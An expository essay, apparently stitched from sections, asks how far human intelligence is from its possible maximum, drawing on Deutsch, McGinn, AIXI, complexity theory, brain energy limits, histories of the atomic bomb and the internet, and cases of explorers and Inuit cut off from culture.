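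Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. One commenter says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but without knowing why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again. Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The commenter answers that the understanding then belongs to the man and the pencil together. If computers are included, we can infer little about an unaided brain from universality.

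If universality is all or nothing, a person must need some minimum intelligence to be a universal explainer, perhaps an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. Anyone who holds this view must explain why someone ten points below that threshold can never grasp certain truths, when an extra ten points above it only help a person grasp them sooner. If there is no threshold, universality comes in degrees, and some possible mind may have more of it than the cleverest human.

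Harris asks Deutsch to suppose that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that nobody born since had scored any higher. Harris thinks that nobody would have discovered what Turing discovered, and that humanity would have missed everything that followed. Deutsch rejects the premise. He regards IQ as a kind of knowledge, which depends on culture, so the next generation could be as able as the one before the plague. He adds that people did live in something like Harris's scenario for most of human history, because their cultures suppressed new ideas even though they had all the ability they needed. That would explain why farming took so long to appear without assuming that people lacked intelligence. But his answer works only if people differ in ability mostly because of what they have learned, and the theory of computation can't settle that question, which is about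 brains and genes.

A large enough difference in degree may also matter as much as a difference in kind. Harris points out that minds no cleverer than ours but a million times faster would do about 20,000 years of thinking every week. Deutsch replies that they would have to get one year ahead of us before they got 20,000 years ahead, and that the same technology would let people speed up their own brains. When Harris asks what happens if the fast machines come first, Deutsch calls this a bit implausible but doesn't claim it is impossible. Both men accept that minds much faster than ours are possible, so even if Deutsch is right about understanding, humans could be far below the limit on speed.

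### McGinn's two limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn is known for the idea of *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a truth if its ways of forming concepts could never reach that truth. He has suggested that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. In his 2025 essay *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn gives an example inspired by Thomas Nagel's work. People can learn everything about a bat's brain but not what it is like to be a bat. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because only a creature with similar experiences can know that.

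This sort of closure doesn't place humans below a greater mind, because a superintelligence that had never experienced echolocation would lack the same knowledge. A truth that is closed to humans but open to another mind would count against Deutsch, but no human could give an example without grasping it. People could notice only their own confusion, and they are confused about many problems that later turn out to be soluble. The disagreement between McGinn and Deutsch is therefore very hard to test.

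McGinn's main argument in the 2025 essay is that intelligence has a maximum because there is only so much reality to understand. He starts from an episode of *Star Trek* about the Organians, beings as far above humans as humans are above amoebas, and doubts that such a gap makes sense. He argues that nobody could be vastly better than us at draughts, because a player can only get so good at it, or at basic logic, because a mind that has grasped the truth cannot improve on it. McGinn speculates that humans are already about nine tenths of the way to the maximum, and he expects science to wind down.

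His own list of examples includes chess. He doubts that the Organians would be much better at it than we are, but computer programs already are. Knowing the rules of something is very different from seeing what follows from them. Arithmetic is an even clearer case. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a program, it can't prove every truth about whole numbers.

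McGinn's newer figure of nine tenths also depends on an estimate of how much there is to know in total. He has long argued that humans may be unable to grasp some truths. If so, they can't include those truths when they estimate how much is left to know, which is a reason to distrust the figure.

### The best possible agent

One scale of intelligence has a maximum with an exact mathematical definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. Its environment responds with observations and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

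In the Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. That 50% is the task ceiling, and the other 50% is irreducible error. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a player who notices can guess two heads and be right 81% of the time. An intelligent player does well in both games without knowing beforehand which one it is playing.

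To get one score for all environments, Legg and Hutter add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1 by definition. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, one 3 bits long with a weight of 1/8 and one 5 bits long with a weight of 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second would score 0.1, while one that earned 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second would score only about 0.08.

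The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although a polynomial also produces those four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The scale has a maximum, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language could change which of two agents ranks higher.

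Hutter designed AIXI, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed, gives shorter hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he writes that it "could therefore be called the most intelligent agent". Even AIXI would not always succeed, because success also depends on luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets the money by saying yes but, without knowing it, will be shot for saying yes to the thirteenth. Since yes has earned money every time before, it is still the intelligent answer to the thirteenth question, and someone not intelligent enough to spot that pattern might survive.

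Nobody can build AIXI, because weighing every hypothesis exactly would in effect require it to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist, however fast or clever the computer.

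Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, asked whether a program could at least make a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's choices, though nobody might be able to tell when it had settled. They proved that no program can do this for AIXI in its standard form. A program can do it for a version whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible, but there is no guarantee of how long this will take.

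Every real mind, including any superintelligence, is therefore below the top of this scale. Nobody knows how far below it humans are, because it is impossible to find the exact complexity of every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests making the measure more practical by also accounting for how long programs take to run. That would give a usable test, but AIXI would no longer be the standard at the top.

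### Hard problems

Some problems can certainly be solved by a computer, but only with an impractical amount of work. The standard example is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of yes or no to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time.

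Better methods avoid trying every combination, but whether any of them could always be fast depends on whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. If P and NP differ, as most experts believe, no method is fast on every satisfiability problem. *How Smart Are Humans?* says that the worst cases would then take exponential time, but that requires a further assumption, because P differing from NP shows only that the time grows faster than any fixed power. Either way, the restriction applies to every mind that works by computation, so it can't show how close humans are to the top.

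*How Smart Are Humans?* also suggests that the brain's methods may be close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that no method could do much better at one task with the same resources without doing worse at another. There must be some upper bound on efficiency. The Foresight Institute argues that if programs could improve without limit, a man following instructions written on cards could run a superintelligence in real time, which is absurd. But this doesn't show that the brain is near the bound. One commenter on the post objects that people started writing programs and mathematical papers far too recently for evolution to have tuned the brain for them. This is a good reason to expect more room for improvement in mathematics than in, say, recognising faces.

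Some people argue that superhuman AI wouldn't matter much because most important tasks are hard in the technical sense. In Gwern's summary of the argument, even the best mind could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it would get only slightly larger rewards, with small long-term effects. Gwern quotes a calculation by the technology writer Ramez Naam, which assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then build one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could simply copy itself, which would produce a mind as intelligent as the original.

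Gwern argues that we can learn little from worst-case proofs about the cases people care about. One program found a plan for a satisfiability problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, excluding setup time. An approximate answer is also often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is another hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

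Small advantages can also decide outcomes. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, about 2882, with the best program's rating in 2016, 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. Gwern treats this as the chance of winning and calculates that the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The figures are rough because the expected score counts a draw as half a win, but they show how an edge in each game becomes near certainty over a match. Slightly better choices at every move add up in the same way within a game.

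A student of complexity theory who posts as lazygraduatestudent accepts Gwern's technical points but says that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that AI may never predict chaotic systems very accurately. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) prefers to judge what AI can do by the hardness of problems, because hardness has an exact definition and intelligence doesn't. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* replies in effect that proofs of hardness have no practical bearing on what humans or AI can do. That claim is too strong if lazygraduatestudent is right about chaos. But hardness describes the problem, and two minds can still differ enormously in how well they cope with the same hard problem.

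### The brain's energy budget

Physics limits what any brain can compute with the energy it has. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) states the relevant rule, Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The human body is at about 310 kelvin and the brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

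1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* and concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. The energy budget is enough to erase about 7 million bits per operation. One of Carlsmith's methods, which models the brain's mechanisms, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the number of bits per operation could be anywhere from 70,000 to 700 million.

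The comparison is loose for several reasons. An arithmetical operation is not the same as erasing a bit. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the ratio of 7 million would shrink to 7,000. Carlsmith also estimates what a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, which may be far less than the brain itself does. Brains also spend energy on sending signals and keeping cells alive, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offers money for checking one writer's claims about this energy use. The limit is not absolute either, because it applies to erasing information, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) describes research on reversible computing, which aims to avoid erasure. Carlsmith's full report for Open Philanthropy uses the same principle to set an upper bound on the computation needed, but he doesn't consider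 the method airtight.

Even if a brain-sized machine could do 7 million times as many operations on the same power, it wouldn't be 7 million times as intelligent. Carlsmith's figure is for hardware that would be sufficient in principle, and someone would still have to find a program that used it well. The benefit of the extra operations would also depend on the task. In chess, they could allow a much deeper search. In a satisfiability problem that could only be solved by trying every combination, they would allow about 22 more variables. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, they wouldn't help at all, because there is no room for improvement.

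## How nuclear weapons and the internet were made

Theory allows for minds much better than ours, but it can't show how much of what people have built depended on their intelligence. Historians know in some detail what each person contributed to nuclear weapons and the internet, and what each could take from the work of others.

### From radioactivity to the bomb

*The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010), begins in the 1890s, when a few scientists wanted to know what was inside the atom. In Paris, Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium gives off radiation, and Marie and Pierre Curie found two more radioactive elements. In Cambridge, J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. His student Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1903 that radioactivity comes from atoms breaking down, and in 1919 he turned nitrogen atoms into oxygen. By then, Albert Einstein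 had worked out that a small amount of mass is equivalent to an enormous amount of energy. In 1932, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge.

The physicists who first split atoms weren't trying to make a weapon, and some of the best physicists alive doubted that anyone would soon get useful energy out of atoms. The method was to fire positively charged particles at atoms, but the nucleus is also positive and repels them, so only about one in a million hit a nucleus. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the hope of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a report of Rutherford's remarks and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. He didn't know which element would sustain one.

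Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms in 1934 without recognising what they had done. Fermi had realised that neutrons, having no charge, could enter a nucleus without being repelled, and his group bombarded 63 elements with them, including uranium. Some scientists noticed that the products from uranium resembled lighter elements, but others thought Fermi had made new, heavier ones. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the products was barium, which is far lighter than uranium. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the split released, and Frisch named the process fission.

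The evidence for fission was within reach for about four years before anybody understood it. A better mind with Fermi's results might have saved those years, so this is a rare sign from a real discovery that there is room for intelligence above the human level. But that mind might also have needed better chemistry. Hahn and Strassmann were specialists in radioactive substances, and identifying barium took laboratory skill as well as reasoning.

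The news then travelled quickly. Niels Bohr heard it in Copenhagen, checked it on the ship to New York and told a conference in Washington in January 1939. That August, Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The United States committed to a full-scale programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, put the peak workforce at 130,000 and the cost by the end of the war at $2.2 billion. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 in a once-secret personnel report. Turnover was so high that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimates that it made about 485,000 of them by August 1945, though anyone who left and returned may count twice. The $2.2 billion figure seems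 to include some post-war spending. Monthly accounts from an earlier official history, copied out by a commenter on Wellerstein's article, add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and reach $2.19 billion only in December 1946.

The number of workers is a poor guide to how much thinking the bomb required. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, employed a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the project's peak workforce. Most of the others built or ran huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State, which would still have been needed if the designers had thought a thousand times faster. American industry could afford these plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average cost of $5 billion in 1996 prices for each of the first four devices, or $20 billion in total, while the country spent $64 billion on tanks.

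Other countries had able physicists who knew about fission, but none had a bomb by 1945. Gosling explains that Germany occupied France in 1940, Britain lacked the resources while fighting for survival, the German government never formed a coherent strategy, and Japan ran short of materials. These reasons make industry and safety look more important than ability, but America had exceptional people as well as more factories, because Szilard, Fermi and many other physicists had fled there from Hitler and Mussolini.

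### From packets to the Web

The internet depends on *packet switching*. A packet network cuts a message into small blocks, labels each with its destination and sends them separately over lines that many users share. The receiving computer puts the blocks back together. A traditional telephone call, by contrast, reserves a line for as long as it lasts, even when nobody is speaking.

Paul Baran, at the American research organisation RAND, and Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), each devised packet switching in the 1960s. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) adds a third group, at MIT, where Leonard Kleinrock published a theoretical paper in 1961, and says that none of the three groups knew about the others' work. Kleinrock co-wrote the history, and Davies later disputed Kleinrock's claim to the idea.

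In 1965 Lawrence Roberts and Thomas Merrill connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by telephone line. The computers worked well together, but the telephone system was inadequate for the job. Roberts then joined the US defence research agency now called DARPA to plan a network, the ARPANET. At a conference in 1967, Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury told Roberts about the work at NPL and RAND. The Americans adopted the British word "packet" and raised the planned line speed from 2.4 to 50 kilobits a second. The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built the switching machines, and by the end of 1969 the network had four host computers.

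The ARPANET's early software was designed for a network that never lost data, and a program could stop if any was lost. Bob Kahn wanted to join networks of different kinds, including radio networks, where interference was normal. In 1973 he asked Vint Cerf to help him design new rules, or *protocols*, for exchanging data. Their first version recovered every lost packet. This worked for files but not for conversation, where a late word is worse than a missing one. Cerf and Kahn might have foreseen this problem by thinking harder, but experiments with speech were enough to reveal it. The designers then divided the protocol into two, TCP and IP, and the ARPANET switched to them on 1 January 1983.

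In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN, proposed the World Wide Web, which lets a reader follow a link from a page on one computer to a page on another. The Web comes closest to a lone invention in this history, but Doug Engelbart's group, whose laboratory was the second site on the ARPANET, had built an early system of linked text in the 1960s. Berners-Lee also had a working network that its designers had left open to uses they hadn't thought of.

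### What one person could have done alone

Both projects drew on a great deal that already existed:

| | Nuclear weapons | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | Quantum theory; Einstein's equation for mass and energy | Binary logic; the theory of queues |
| Instruments | Photographic plates, radiation detectors, particle accelerators | Computers that many people could use at once |
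| Industry | Mining, chemical engineering, electric power | Telephone lines, electronics manufacturing |
| Institutions | University laboratories, scientific journals, the Army Corps of Engineers | DARPA, RAND, NPL, universities |

Someone with Fermi's abilities living in 1700 might have made great advances in mechanics, but he could not have worked out that uranium atoms split. Chemists didn't identify uranium until 1789, and nobody in 1700 could detect radiation, so he would have had no facts to reason from. The task ceiling was low for everyone, and a superintelligence would have faced the same limit.

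Packet switching depended less on new facts than nuclear weapons did. Telegraph offices in 1850 already received messages and passed them on to the next office, so someone with Baran's abilities might have thought of cutting long messages into pieces. The idea would have been of little use, because clerks would have had to sort the pieces by hand. Even with the idea, one person couldn't have built anything like the internet alone.

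### How often several people have the same idea

Like Baran and Davies, many inventors have independently made the same invention at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such inventions. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn assumed that mental ability hardly changes and treated the stock of earlier inventions as a more fundamental cause.

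Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of independent discoveries prove that several people can have the same idea but don't show how often this happens, because nobody listed the ideas that only one person had. He uses other studies to estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

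If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy thinks somebody else is more likely to publish an idea that people can see will be important, because more people are looking for it. If the chance is 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

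Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked only at important inventions, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55%) he found more than one serious attempt or workable description. For 72 (38%) he found more than one success or near-success. He admits that it was often hard to tell whether the inventors were independent. Even so, his results don't support Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at about the same time.

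Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that displaced the work they relied on, so that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. When several papers displaced the same older work, they counted these as multiple discoveries. Breakthroughs came in clusters of very uneven size, which contradicts the sociologist Robert Merton's mathematical model, in which large clusters should be very rare. But they think this supports his main claim, made in papers such as *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

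"Inevitable" is too strong for this evidence. Two papers can displace the same older one without making the same discovery, and a study of breakthroughs that happened leaves out the ones everybody missed. Li and colleagues also treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's model of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, which is doubtful because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

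The citation measure can hide simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that if two papers share a breakthrough and one cites the other, the citing paper's score can drop from the highest possible to the lowest. There may therefore be more simultaneous discoveries than Li and colleagues found.

Different people have often made the same discovery independently, which shows that many inventors were replaceable, but their replacements may have been just as exceptional. Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were among the ablest mathematicians in Europe. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) uses them to argue that breakthroughs owe less to a single genius than to a shared culture. But thousands of educated Europeans shared that culture, and only Newton and Leibniz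 are known for inventing calculus.

### Larger teams and harder problems

Researchers also work in larger groups than they once did. A 2007 study of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi found that teams were increasingly replacing solo authors in nearly every field. Counting authors may exaggerate the change. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) suggests that gift authorship, in which people who did little of the work are listed as authors, may be becoming more common.

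Jones attributed the larger teams to what he called the *burden of knowledge*. The more people already know, the longer a newcomer must study before making discoveries. Newcomers can instead specialise more narrowly, but then they need to work with other specialists. In 2009 he published data showing that inventors were making their first invention later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams. One person's share of the relevant knowledge can therefore shrink even if people remain as able as ever.

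*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, compared the rate of progress with the number of researchers. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. By this measure, each researcher achieves less than 6% as much. But the result depends on measuring progress in doublings. Doubling the number on an early chip meant adding a few thousand transistors, while doing so on a recent one means adding tens of billions. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more.

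Researchers still disagree about whether research productivity is falling. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports three objections to the claim that it is. Ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or research may have become less disruptive without becoming less efficient. Other researchers have criticised these objections. There are at least five ways to measure research productivity, and they don't all show the same trend. The number of papers per researcher, for instance, has risen sharply.

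Whether research has become less disruptive is also uncertain. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a 2017 study of 2.9 million American patents that found a decline between 1977 and 2005. That study used the kind of citation index that Kim and colleagues criticise. They found that the index didn't reliably identify Nobel Prize-winning work once they allowed for how often papers were cited. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists evidence that doesn't rely on citations, such as a fall in the rate at which new firms enter the American economy, but that rate can fall for reasons unrelated to scientific discovery.

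Even if ideas are getting harder to find, human intelligence may not be near its upper limit. Progress would slow if few discoveries remained for any mind to make, but it would also slow if many remained that were hard for humans and easy for a more intelligent mind.

### What a star is worth

Some scientists produce far more than others. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and only one has ten. A scientist with ten papers need not be ten times as clever as a scientist with one. Suppose that a paper requires success at eight separate steps, from choosing a problem to getting the result published, and that one scientist is 25% more likely than another to succeed at each. That scientist is then about six times (1.25⁸) as likely to succeed at all eight. Early success also brings money,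 students and a reputation, which make the next paper easier.

In 2010, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues published a better test of how much individuals matter. They studied the coauthors of 112 leading academic life scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and stayed lower. Because the deaths were unexpected, they are unlikely to have resulted from how the research was going, so the fall is good evidence that the scientists had been helping their coauthors. Coauthors who worked on similar ideas were especially affected, which suggests that they lost intellectual help as well as a useful contact. The 5–8% figure also leaves out the papers that the scientists themselves would have written.

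A later study by Azoulay and others found that after a star's death, scientists who hadn't collaborated with the star published more in the field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Some had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, so a field could still gain new ideas after losing a brilliant person.

The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades, and Clancy quotes a study of how differently their work developed. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up areas in which American mathematicians did much less than the size of their community would suggest. When the barriers came down, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. America had plenty of mathematicians, so the lack of a Kolmogorov may have contributed to the gap. But Kolmogorov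 also spent decades attracting and training some of the best young mathematicians in the Soviet Union, so his influence came partly from the school he built.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of intelligence. A star scientist may be valuable because of raw ability, which researchers try to measure in studies of test scores and later achievement, or because of knowledge and judgement that took decades to acquire.

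### Why the histories can't separate the causes

Able people and a rich culture were both present in every one of these cases. Their effects are hard to separate because nobody changed one while keeping the other fixed, for example by giving the physics of 1938 to less able people or by taking it away from Hahn and Meitner. The two causes also strengthen each other. Rutherford's laboratory attracted talented people because talented people had already made it famous, and their discoveries became part of what the next generation learned.

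Even complete records wouldn't let us say what percentage of the bomb was due to intelligence. If it needed both exceptional physicists and a century of accumulated science and industry, removing either would have left no bomb. The records also can't show what a much better mind would have done with the same materials, because everyone involved was human. Fission took four years to recognise, which shows that someone could have been quicker, but we can't tell from this how much quicker a mind could be throughout the project.

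To learn what culture contributed, we need cases where people still had human brains but lost access to accumulated knowledge. This may have happened to some island populations when their toolkits shrank.

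## Explorers, islands and people cut off from culture

An experimenter could separate the effects of brains and culture by taking two groups of equally able people, keeping one from everything that earlier generations had learned, and comparing what the two could do. Nobody could ethically run that experiment, but shipwrecks, epidemics and rising seas have occasionally produced something like it. In these *natural experiments*, people's brains stay the same while their culture shrinks or no longer suits the place they are in. If they then do much worse, the missing culture is the likely reason, provided nothing else changed at the same time, though something else usually did.

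### Lost explorers

In 1845 the British naval officer Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, a sea route along the northern coast of North America. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the expedition as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. According to Boyd's *Culture*, the entire crew of 129 died. Most died of starvation and scurvy, and lead from the tinned food may have weakened them.

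The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", but getting the fat took skills that the sailors lacked. In winter, an Inuit hunter looked for seals' breathing holes in the sea ice. He smelled each hole to check that a seal still used it, felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler and laid a bit of down over the opening. Then he stood still in the dark in five layers of footwear, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He had only driftwood, horn and antler to make a bow from. These materials resist squeezing better than stretching, so Inuit bow-makers lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches.

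Roald Amundsen and his crew spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903, and survived. The Netsilik taught them to catch seals, drive dogs and sew clothes from skins. Nobody has suggested that his men were more intelligent than Franklin's, so the teaching probably mattered a great deal.

The two expeditions differed in other ways too. Amundsen had six companions, and an island that could feed seven visitors might not have fed 129, however skilled they were. Scurvy and lead poisoning make people worse at learning. Franklin's men had about two years in the ice and lived on ship's food for much of that time, while Netsilik children learned throughout childhood. In the Maclean's interview *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich blames Franklin for dismissing the Inuit as ignorant savages and not consulting them. But Franklin died ten months before his men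 left the ships, so his opinions can't fully explain what they did afterwards.

The sailors also had culture, but skills such as navigating by the stars and repairing a steam engine didn't help them catch seals. Their deaths show that able adults may fail to replace missing local knowledge in time, even when their lives depend on it.

Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, tell a similar story from Australia. In 1860 Robert Burke set out from Cooper's Creek with Wills, King and Gray to cross the country to its northern coast. They got there in eight weeks, but Gray died on the way back, and the others found that their support crew had just left the base camp. They tried to reach the nearest settlement, ran out of supplies and couldn't work out how to trap birds or rats. Local Aboriginal people gave them fish and made bread from nardoo, a water fern. The explorers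 began making the bread themselves without learning how to process the plant, which is toxic and hard to digest if prepared wrongly. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because an Aboriginal group, the Yantruwanta, took him in.

These men were already exhausted, so they had an obvious explanation for feeling ill and little reason to suspect the bread. The danger of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is even harder to notice. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over many years. Someone who reasoned carefully from personal experience might decide that soaking and toasting the root was wasted effort. A much better mind that knew no chemistry would have the same misleading experience to reason from, but it might guess sooner that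 the locals had a reason for each step.

All these stories also come from a collection of disasters. *Cultural evolution* (2015) adds eight convicts who escaped from a prison camp in Tasmania in 1822 and fared terribly, although Tasmania is less hostile than the Arctic. Henrich tells Maclean's that he has "a library of these things". A party that learned to live off the land would have made a less interesting story, and without a count of such successes we can't tell how often stranded people fail.

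### Reasoning or copying

Steven Pinker, the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and others argue that humans have succeeded mainly by reasoning. In their account, other animals have mental skills suited to particular surroundings, while humans live in a *cognitive niche*. People build mental models of cause and effect and use them to invent traps, weapons and medicines within a lifetime. In a passage that Boyd and colleagues quote, Pinker writes that these schemes are "devised on the fly in endless combinations suitable to the local ecology". Language then lets people share what they learn, so many people benefit from the effort behind each discovery.

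Boyd and colleagues call their alternative the *cultural niche*. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but doubt that this explains how a tropical ape came to live in the Arctic. They also argue that saving effort on learning isn't enough to explain why imitation made humans so adaptable. Their argument starts from a model by Alan Rogers. To take an invented example, suppose that finding safe mushrooms is worth 10 units, and that working out which ones are safe takes effort equal to 2. People who learn for themselves end up with 8. The first imitators avoid that effort and get almost 10, so imitation spreads. But imitators then increasingly copy each other, and when the mushrooms change, their information is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when its average return has fallen to 8, which is what everybody had before anyone imitated.

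To make the population better off, copying must therefore help people produce better knowledge, not only save them effort. One way is to copy when a problem is hard and experiment when it is easy. Another is to start from a good bow and make small changes, since small random changes are much more likely to improve it than large ones. People can also combine the best features of several successful hunters' bows without knowing why they work.

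This argument doesn't refute the cognitive niche theory, because its defenders also say that human knowledge accumulates. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether people understand what they use. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons. The practice works without their understanding it, as it does for cooks who put ash in maize, but somebody may have understood the danger when the practice began.

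The history of the Greenland kayak gives some support to both accounts, because one hunter set out to solve a known problem and others found the solution by accident. Hunters there couldn't shoot from kayaks because the boats veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his boat, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters copied him, but their plates were so crude that they hid them under the water out of embarrassment. They found that a plate in this position kept the boat steady, and small improvements over the next 50 years produced the modern keel.

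### Tools that people remembered but couldn't make

The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland avoids several of the problems with the explorer cases, because they were living in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew most. The survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as was the custom, which left fewer tools to copy. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 respectively, found no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged fishing spears other Inuit used. The snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. People couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams.

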